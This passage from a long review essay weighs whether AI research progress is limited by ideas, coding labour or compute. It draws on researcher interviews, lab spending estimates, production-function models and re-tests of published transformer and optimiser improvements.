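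A doctoral student said this might be so hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a small minority have a very large effect. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out that minority, and machine learning models tend to learn what is typical of their training data rather than what is exceptional. One of Forethought's interviewees described a similar pattern, a power law, but the student's conclusion is gloomier. If a few ideas matter far more than the rest, selecting them well is very valuable, but a system has few examples from which to learn how.

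Eleven interviewees mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. One frontier researcher called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could reliably evaluate their own answers. On that view, labour is scarce because people have to use their judgement to check the models' answers.

The counts are less reliable than they look, because someone who never mentioned compute in an open-ended conversation may still think it matters. Field also identified the themes alone, so no second reader checked whether fifteen people really made the same distinction.

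### What the interviews say about the supply of ideas

These findings don't show that researchers generally believe good ideas are plentiful. The closest evidence comes from Forethought's interviews, where Researcher 2 guessed that improvements to architecture, data curation, optimisers (the rules for updating a model's parameters) and the number formats used in training could each bring another doubling in speed. One interviewee named many of the same areas, but added that testing improvements there would still take compute.

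Owen's interviewees said that hypotheses were quick to form, but they didn't say that those hypotheses were good. One interviewee called the choice of topic "high leverage", and so evidently thought some topics were better than others.

The interviews with 15 people in the study by Field and colleagues don't show that ideas are scarce, either, because the participants were mostly talking about what would be hard for AI systems. A laboratory could employ plenty of people with excellent ideas even if no AI system could match them. Ideation would then be hard to automate, but it wouldn't be what limits the laboratory today. It might become the limit later if AI systems did everything else and the same people had to supply ideas for a hundred times as many experiments.

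The answers also differ largely because the questions did. Owen asked researchers about their day, and they talked about coding, which takes up most of it. Forethought asked researchers to imagine unlimited labour, and they talked about compute. When the subject was automation, many talked about creativity and taste, which they thought machines lacked. These answers are compatible, so the same researcher could have given all three.

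Asking researchers how they would use extra resources comes closer to identifying what limits their progress. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States in 2022 and received full or partial answers from more than 500. They asked what respondents would do first if their current project's budget doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

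This suggests that skilled people were scarcer than chips, at least in 2022 and outside the largest laboratories. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey were academics. People who already used a lot of compute were more worried about running short of it, which fits what Douglas said about Gemini. The 52% combines people who would hire researchers with people who would hire programmers, so it doesn't show whether ideas or coding was the problem.

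Compute also did not stop most projects from starting. In the survey, 43% of respondents said they had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, though 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. A researcher who shrinks an experiment to fit the available chips may not think of compute as the bottleneck, even if the smaller experiment is much less informative.

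### Forecasts and rival readings of the evidence

Owen also asked his interviewees how AI would affect their work over the next five years. Two expected modest help with easier software tasks, and one of them described a productivity gain of 20% to 50% as very optimistic. Four expected steadily better assistants that would fully automate few tasks. The remaining two expected agents to write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. All eight expected automation to focus on implementation rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

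The forecasts still have three years to run, but after two years the two extreme optimists look closest to the truth. Karpathy's agent, which ran 700 experiments in two days, did much of what they described, although on a small model. The upper bound of 50% looks too low if self-reports are even roughly right, since METR's respondents put the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times. In July, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model reports a gain of about 4 times, with strong warnings about interpreting it. Anthropic also reports that Mythos increased the lines of code its staff merged eightfold, but more code need not mean more research. Only 4 of 18 people in an Anthropic survey thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software around it. The forecast that people would still do the planning is less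 secure than it seemed. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

Researchers who see the same progress can disagree widely about where it will lead. Field and colleagues found that people at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to AI systems that automate AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. They used Claude to sort the transcripts for this comparison. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work because he thought of research as an enormous search through the settings that affect a model. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea beforehand.

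These two people disagree about what AI research consists of. If it is a search through settings, progress depends almost entirely on execution, and a system that runs experiments quickly will advance rapidly. If it depends on occasional ideas that nobody can recognise in advance, the same system may run a huge number of experiments and still miss those ideas.

Researchers at frontier companies might have better information about which view is right. Some said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics described the opposite pressure, from a culture that rewards criticism and treats talk of explosive progress as slightly cranky. The split between company researchers and academics is therefore weak evidence for either side.

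More data may not resolve it. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They found that participants often talked past one another because they had different models of how automation would proceed:

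- **Explosion:** AI systems do a growing share of the research, which speeds up the automation of the rest.
- **Fizzle:** AI systems do a growing share of the research, but the results aren't enough to keep improving the systems, and progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI systems write the code and run the experiments, but progress can go only as fast as the work they can't do, such as devising whole new research programmes.
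- **Expanding pie:** as AI systems take over some tasks, people discover that further progress needs new kinds of human contribution.

All four models are compatible with AI systems writing more code each year, so that trend isn't evidence for one over the others. People who expect fast progress see every newly automated task as a step towards automating the rest. Those who expect slow progress think these tasks were automated first because they are unusually easy to specify and check, so success with them is only weak evidence about harder work. Failures are just as ambiguous, since when an AI system struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one person sees a basic lack of intelligence and another sees poor software that somebody will soon fix.

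For *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams of four applied AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper using AI tools. They found AI useful for refining ideas and carrying out plans they had already specified, but they struggled to check and combine its output in the time available. Checking could remain a human task, as the expanding pie model suggests, or AI systems could learn to do it next. A 100-minute exercise with volunteers from one organisation is too little evidence to decide between these possibilities.

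Toner and colleagues suggest signs more informative than the amount of code. A company that laid off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists would probably expect AI to take over engineering before ideas and judgement. A company that gave a growing share of its compute to experiments designed by AI systems would show that it trusted their taste. Companies rarely publish such figures.

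## What spending and production estimates show

Laboratories seldom publish how they divide their spending, but some figures have appeared in leaks to journalists and stock-exchange filings. A company presumably expects progress from what it pays for, even if its researchers say otherwise in interviews. Inferring from a budget what is in short supply requires some economics, and economists had their own version of the claim that ideas are plentiful long before language models existed.

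### Plentiful ideas and rising effort

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The number of combinations grows very quickly, from 45 possible pairs with ten techniques to nearly half a million with 1,000. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by generating new ideas than by processing an abundance of potential ones into usable form. Like Favaro and Clark, he used Edison as his example. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts that Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb in search of a good filament, and listing the materials was presumably easier than testing them.

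Weitzman's argument supports the claim that candidate ideas are plentiful. It gives less support to the claim that execution limits progress, because "processing" could include choosing which combinations to try as well as trying them.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues seem to disagree with him in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2018; final version 2020). They treat economic growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. The number of researchers has risen greatly but growth has not sped up, so research productivity must have fallen. Each time it halves, the economy needs twice as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes many times the number of researchers it took in the early 1970s.

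The two papers are compatible because Weitzman counts combinations that nobody has tried, while Bloom and colleagues measure how much growth each researcher produces. If a field has a million untested combinations and its hit rate falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40, it still has far more candidates than it can test, but each success takes twice as many tests.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) treats ideas as random draws from a distribution in which extremely good ones are very rare. It shows that growth can still be exponential if the number of draws grows as fast as the number of possible combinations of existing ideas. For example, if the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution with an average score of 1, the best of 10 ideas scores about 2.9 on average, the best of 100 about 5.2, and the best of 1,000 about 7.5. Each further gain of about 2.3 points requires testing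 ten times as many ideas.

Not everyone accepts that ideas are getting harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder", because chips had already become about 32 million times as dense, and doubling their density again is a different task from doubling it the first time. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports a more direct challenge by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who studied four decades of data on American companies. They found that companies get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research than before, and that turning those ideas into growth hasn't become harder.

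Machine learning has a small example in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. With 82 improvements, contestants made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. According to The Decoder, both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, and the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR considers the figure very uncertain, but it fits Weitzman's picture of a field with plenty of ideas to try, where it takes a lot of work to find out which are good.

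### Where the computing budget goes

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had divided its compute spending in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running models for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, Epoch added the two figures to estimate research and development compute at $5 billion.

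Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs that produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give about $400 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the total.

The press reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year were projections. Epoch's assumption about the accounts matters less, because counting research compute as $1 billion instead of $2 billion would raise the final runs' share only to about 12%.

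Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used these disclosures to make similar estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports measured figures for Olmo 3, a family of open models, of 1.49 million GPU-hours for the final runs and 6.85 million for development. The table compares these figures with those for Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

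| Developer or model | Final training runs as a share of R&D compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | Estimated spending |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | Estimated spending |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | GPU-hours |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | Estimated spending |
| SmolLM3 | 63% | GPU-hours |

An earlier estimate made experiments look less expensive than these figures do. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the final run would use a little under half of the total.

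SmolLM3 may be the exception because Hugging Face mostly chose among designs that other laboratories had already published. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern within a single project, the speech model Moshi. The final run took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending on the component and training phase, and the share was much higher for the language model, the most standard component, than for the others. Denain and Wu likewise expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to test it properly.

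Companies also use development compute for work other than testing ideas. They generate training data and train models they never release, and some of the compute is wasted. In the Moshi project, failed runs used about a tenth of development compute. Ablations, which remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes, also used about a tenth.

Even so, these companies apparently spend far more on finding out what works than on using what they have found. Spending on experiments would be high if candidate ideas were plentiful and expensive to test, but it would also be high if a laboratory had poor judgement and tested many bad ideas, so we can't tell from the size of the budget which explanation is right.

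### What an extra dollar buys

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain how to estimate each input's contribution to progress from a laboratory's budget. Suppose a laboratory spends $67 million a year on research compute and $33 million on researchers. Adding 1% more compute would cost $670,000, and adding 1% more researchers would cost $330,000. If the laboratory has divided its money well, the last dollar spent on each produces the same amount of progress, because otherwise it could make more progress by moving money from one to the other. In that case, 1% more compute must produce roughly twice as much progress as 1% more researchers.

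They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest went on compute and the proportions stayed constant, doubling the number of researchers would increase research effort by 26%, and doubling the compute would increase it by 59%. The compute figure is close to Douglas's improvised guess about Gemini, though that may be a coincidence. The calculation also assumes that laboratories correctly judge what they get for their money, since otherwise their budgets would reflect only what they believe researchers and compute contribute.

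Measured per dollar, no input is a bottleneck in a laboratory that divides its money well and can buy as much of every input as it wants, because an extra dollar is equally useful wherever the laboratory spends it. Shortages persist only where money can't easily buy more. Companies can buy more chips, though they sometimes have to wait. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, including compute to serve users, roughly three times its 2025 budget. No company could triple its number of researchers with exceptional judgement in a year.

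This may help explain why frontier laboratories pay a few researchers so much more than other skilled staff. If a company spends $5 billion a year on research compute, someone whose choices save 1% of it is worth $50 million a year. The company could sensibly pay that person tens of millions of dollars even if the next-best candidate were only slightly worse. High pay therefore suggests that good judgement is scarce, but it doesn't show that the best researchers are many times better than the rest. Their pay could also rise simply because larger compute budgets make mistakes more expensive.

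In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer argues that doubling the number of researchers doesn't double research output because the additional researchers have much weaker research taste. This is plausible, but the post offers no measurements.

High pay has other possible explanations. A researcher who moves from a rival knows which ideas the rival has already tried, which could save the new employer many experiments. Some highly paid people may be unusually good at execution, such as keeping a training run going on tens of thousands of chips. A high salary shows that someone is hard to replace, but it doesn't identify which of their abilities is rare.

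### Why laboratories don't hire more programmers

Douglas's question about why Google didn't move thousands more employees to Gemini applies to the whole industry. Laboratories have plenty of money and millions of programmers to hire from, so if coding labour were the bottleneck, they would surely have hired enough programmers by now.

A laboratory could be badly short of coding labour and still have good reasons not to hire another thousand programmers. One is the organisational difficulty that Douglas himself mentioned. The same arithmetic that makes ideas plentiful makes large teams hard to coordinate, because 10 people make 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other and 100 people make 4,950. Far fewer people can track down silent bugs like the one at Hugging Face than can write ordinary code. Hiring also puts secrecy at risk, since each new employee learns which methods work and may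 later take that knowledge to a competitor.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. These figures include sales and product staff, so they don't show how much of the growth was in research staff.

AI coding systems provide a better test because a company can add more of them without recruiting or managing more people. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it evidently thought the coding was worth more. Laboratories would have little use for these systems if coding labour were already abundant.

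OpenAI didn't give the starting share, so the share might still be small after a hundredfold increase. The growth reflects better coding models as well as a greater need for code. But the growth is hard to reconcile with the view that laboratories already had all the coding labour they could use.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

More labour helps less if every idea eventually needs an expensive experiment. It helps more if researchers can make up for missing compute by choosing and designing experiments carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to measure which is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu use a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields:

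F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits effective research effort. If σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

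The following table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute doesn't, if the two have equal weight and effort starts at 1.

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 |

With σ at 0.5, even infinite labour could at most double research effort. But when labour only doubles, all the values of σ except the extreme case of 0 give almost the same result. A laboratory that found it useful to double its coding capacity has therefore learned little about what a hundredfold increase would do.

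In Whitfill and Wu's second formula, algorithms improve at the rate θ × A^φ × F^λ, where F is effort, A is the quality of the algorithms so far, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for the effort people waste when many work in parallel. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress. If φ is below 1, constant effort brings ever slower proportional improvement, the pattern Bloom and colleagues describe.

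To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much of it per employee. On this estimate, companies can easily substitute labour and compute for each other.

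They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. Tests at close to full scale need more compute as the largest models grow, so they divided research compute by the compute used for training. This gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

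The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages and a company buys six times as much compute per employee. It seems to have readily replaced people with compute. Now suppose its largest training runs have also grown sixfold. Each full-scale experiment then costs three times as much relative to wages, yet the company still runs the same number per employee, so it seems unable to do without experiments however expensive they become.

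Which of the two models fits better therefore depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models. If Dean's screening at a thousandth of full scale works well, raw compute is closer to the right measure. If promising changes often fail in large models, as Douglas described, the number of near-frontier experiments matters more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that better algorithms could ease the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second model that doesn't help, because better algorithms improve the final training run just as much, and the experiments have to grow with it.

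The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much that year on everything else as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be "badly wrong" if it changed.

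The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute also weakens that estimate in another way. The second model statistically holds training compute constant, so it holds research compute constant too. The estimate then depends on how the number of employees changed with prices, and the employee figures include people who don't work on research.

The first estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. The 0.89 value would make labour and compute mild complements. The estimate is therefore less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they say their checks all gave qualitatively similar results. Even a reliable value of σ would not settle the question about ideas, because L includes the work of thinking of experiments, choosing them and debugging them.

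### How much better AI systems add to research

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They ask instead how much research effort increases when AI systems improve, and whether that increase is enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips.

Their calculation follows a loop in which better AI systems add to research effort, more effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI systems. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of training algorithms have both been tripling each year, so efficiency has risen roughly in proportion to effort. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern elsewhere, with a steady pace of improvement requiring rapidly growing effort.

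They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. On these figures, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each additional point on the index increased research effort by more than about 15%.

To estimate the actual increase, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and was released when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Even the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview is only about 9% per point, compounded over those 16 points, which is below the threshold.

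The gain in research effort could be much smaller, because speeding up staff doesn't add compute. If labour has a weight of one-third, as the salary estimate suggests, a fourfold increase in labour raises research effort only 1.6 times, or about 3% a point. But the threshold might also be lower. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates for three areas of AI research in which a 1% increase in effort brings a 1.2% to 1.9% improvement. At 1.9%, the threshold would fall to about 8%. Two of the paper's authors, introducing an earlier version for METR (2026), called its calibration "very loose".

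The calculation treats research effort as a single quantity, so it can't show whether coding or judgement contributes more. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of taste as one reason AI systems might help with only part of the research process, but they leave modelling it to future work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into separate tasks and assumes they are complements, so faster coding can speed up research only up to a limit, as in Amdahl's law. The paper doesn't measure this relationship, and it leaves out the possibility that compute for experiments limits progress.

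Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could experiment by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper alternative would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. It would help to ask separately about twice as many good programmers and twice as many people who are good at choosing what to test.

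## What became of published machine learning ideas

Published papers are a more direct way to count good ideas than production estimates. Researchers have proposed many changes to model design and training, usually with an experiment in which the change helped. Occasionally another team reimplements a batch of these changes in a single codebase and checks how many still help.

### Changes to the transformer

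By 2021 researchers had spent three years proposing improvements to the transformer, yet the most widely used models were still close to the original. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why. They rebuilt dozens of the proposals at Google and found that most made no meaningful difference. They tested each change on a model with 223 million parameters, trained on about 34 billion tokens, and held either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant. Every version used the same hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate.

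These results are hard to turn into a hit rate. Some of the 51 variants are routine choices, such as the number of layers, rather than published ideas. Fifteen variants finished training with a lower loss than the baseline, but only seven were lower by more than 0.03. Those seven represent about two ideas. Four put a gate in the layers that process each token separately, and three give the model more parameters but use only some of them for each token.

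Narang and colleagues noticed that the successful changes were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had developed them in the software used for the re-test. Noam Shazeer, who gives even a brilliant idea a 2% chance of working, co-wrote the re-test and had proposed several of the changes that succeeded. He may have better ideas than most people, or an idea may work better in the software where its inventor developed it.

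Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and scored them on 12 sets of questions. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points, and its average score typically varied by about 0.2 percentage points.

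Six of the 19 changes beat the baseline by more than chance would normally explain, and six did worse. But 19 tests at the usual 5% significance level have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive, so Zhao and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold. Only two improvements passed it, and five changes were clearly harmful. One of those two improvements then failed in all three attempts to train a 3-billion-parameter model with it.

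By that standard, 1 in 19 published improvements held up. A more generous standard would count the seven changes that had looked at least slightly helpful in the smaller model and completed training in the larger one. All seven beat the larger model's baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once, but one unlucky run probably can't explain gaps several times the usual variation. Three of the seven include the same change to how attention handles queries and keys, so they aren't seven separate ideas. The hit rate in this one study could be from 5% to 37%, depending on how strict the standard is.

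One of the 19 was the attention gate that Qiu and colleagues had found helpful in a 15-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues tested it together with the change to queries and keys. The pair scored only 0.3 points above the baseline, which could be chance, and slightly below the queries-and-keys change alone. Qiu and colleagues used about 17 times as many tokens, so the gate may need longer training, or a larger model. It may also have helped only in their set-up, and the two experiments are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

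How good an idea looks also depends on the test. Replacing a standard step in attention with a simpler function, the sigmoid, raised the model's loss by 2.4% but lowered its score on the questions by 16 points. A team that screened ideas by loss alone might have thought this change nearly harmless.

### Faster ways to train

Researchers have proposed even more optimisers, the rules for updating a model's parameters. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) listed more than a hundred in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*. They tested 15 popular ones on eight problems, using more than 50,000 training runs, and found none that consistently beat Adam, an established optimiser. Trying several optimisers with their default settings worked about as well as carefully tuning one. The problems were small and none involved a transformer, so these results might not apply to language models.

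Later papers claimed that new optimisers could train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, a version of Adam that had become the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser by changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any value that helped, until no further change did. They tuned only the smaller models this way, and used the trend in the best settings to choose settings for the largest. They measured speed by estimating how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss as each alternative. If AdamW needed 1.2 times as many, they counted the alternative as 1.2 times as fast.

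After this tuning, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast, and average test scores didn't improve. Many of the larger claims had come from comparisons with a badly tuned baseline. Several papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Changing just the learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, so executing the old idea properly helped more in that case than any of the new ideas.

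Muon, one of the best of the new optimisers, adjusts whole matrices of parameters together rather than each parameter separately. Wen and colleagues' trend implied that it would be slightly worse than AdamW in a model with 7 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the overall magnitude of each matrix fixed during training. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gave a speed-up of about 10%, but the variant gave 20 to 30%, and its lead grew in longer runs. A model with 8 billion parameters also reached a lower loss with the variant than with AdamW. That comparison is less convincing because the hyperparameters for both were chosen by hand, which Wen and colleagues had warned against.

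*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) concludes that optimisers of this kind help in many settings, but that the size of the gain depends strongly on how researchers measure it. It also depends on how much tuning a team can do. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that Muon benefits much more than some other optimisers from being tuned separately for each task. In the paper's contest for optimisers that need no manual tuning, a variant of AdamW came first among 13 entries, as it had in the previous round.

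### How much came from a few large changes

Most published improvements are small or disappear when someone else tests them, yet training has become far more efficient. One study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out which changes were responsible.

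Researchers started with a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most individual changes had reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped: multiplying the separate estimates, including the gain from the transformer itself, gave 21.7 times, but the measured total was only 7.9 times. Shazeer's remark that improvements often fail to combine seems to apply here too.

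Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of different sizes alongside LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Most of the later changes they tested seemed to help by about the same factor at every scale.

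There was another change whose value grew with scale. Researchers had at first thought that a growing compute budget should go mostly on larger models. Later work found that the amount of training data should grow just as fast, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these gains to the amount of compute that developers used in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
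|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |

The total gain is about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The first share is therefore ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 0.72.

These figures fit poorly with the view that progress is mainly a sum of small improvements. Favaro and Clark accept that a few ideas changed the field, but they attribute most progress to the smaller improvements in between, which account for only about an eighth of the gain in these figures.

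The estimate also leaves a factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 unexplained. Some of that may come from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, or from many small changes they missed. If small changes explained the whole factor, their share would rise to about 28%.

The answer also depends on the starting point. The gain is only about 9.6-fold when measured from the early transformer instead of the LSTM, and the smaller changes then account for about 42% of it. A laboratory that already has the transformer might reasonably care more about that figure.

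A measure of training efficiency also leaves out much of what engineers do, such as making changes that keep a large run from failing or let thousands of chips work together. Without these changes, nobody could have trained transformers at the scale where they are supposedly 352 times as efficient as LSTMs. The 72% therefore doesn't measure how much ideas contribute compared with execution, because the transformer became so valuable only when people built much larger systems.

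The extrapolation is also very long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues varied their estimate of how fast the transformer's advantage grows by 25% in each direction, and the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they acknowledge that LSTMs might have done better with more tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs.

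If the most valuable ideas show their full benefit only at scale, Dean's method of screening ideas on tiny models could discard some of them. It probably wouldn't have discarded the transformer, which was about 8 times as efficient even in small experiments, but it could easily have missed the better balance between model size and data, because the old and new rules for setting that balance gave similar results at the sizes researchers first tested.

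That mistake was largely one of execution. Later researchers traced it to using models that were too small, failing to count some of the parameters, and choosing a bad setting for the start of training. People already knew they needed to find the best balance, but they lacked a good enough experiment.

### Three ideas that worked

The histories of successful ideas can also suggest what was missing before each one worked. The transformer seems to have needed little compute. Sutskever told Patel that it was built on 8 to 64 GPUs, and he thought 64 of those were equivalent to about two of today's. AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, used two GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the largest scales of 2017. Many groups could have afforded enough chips to notice a difference that large, so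 by then what was missing was probably the idea.

Compute still mattered in some cases. The transformer's advantage shrinks in small models, so someone who had thought of it in the 1990s might have seen little benefit on the computers of the time. The original design also needed some fixing. It applied normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size, after each main layer. Narang and colleagues note that every current version applies it before each layer instead, because this makes training work better.

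Researchers proposed mixture-of-experts models, which divide a network into specialised parts, decades before they became useful for large language models, so the basic idea can't have been what was missing. In Narang and colleagues' re-test, a mixture-of-experts transformer had almost three times as many parameters as the baseline but needed only about 5% more computation. Its final loss was 1.785, compared with 1.838 for the baseline. A later version called the Switch Transformer had about five times as many parameters as the baseline and reached a loss of 1.758.

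Mixture-of-experts models need enough memory for all the experts, even though each token uses only a few of them. Developers therefore need many chips and software to divide the model among them. Researchers added experts to the transformer using Mesh TensorFlow, Google's software for splitting large models across chips. Engineering difficulties and limited compute probably caused the long delay, though doubts about whether the extra complexity was worthwhile may have contributed.

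The third example is training models to reason, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. In the basic form Sutskever described to Patel, the model works through a problem in perhaps thousands of steps, and a grader scores the answer. Training then makes all the steps more or less likely in future, depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although the models cost more to run.

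Sutskever doubted that o1 had needed an exceptional amount of compute. The idea of rewarding correct answers is also simple. A more likely obstacle was the need for a fairly capable starting model, because a model learns little from this method until it sometimes gets a hard problem right. If so, the idea couldn't have worked well much earlier, however skilfully people carried it out.

One possible refinement is a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt whether it is going well, much as a chess player knows that losing a piece is bad before the game ends. The model could then learn from a mistake without waiting for the final score. It is still disputed whether this idea has a basic difficulty or just hasn't been made to work yet. Patel recalled that the R1 paper had found such estimates hard to make, because an attempt can develop in so many ways. Sutskever called that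 "such lack of faith in deep learning" and expected value functions to prove useful.

### Bad ideas and bad tests

When a published idea fails a re-test, the idea may be bad, or the people testing it may have implemented it badly, chosen the wrong settings or used too small a model.

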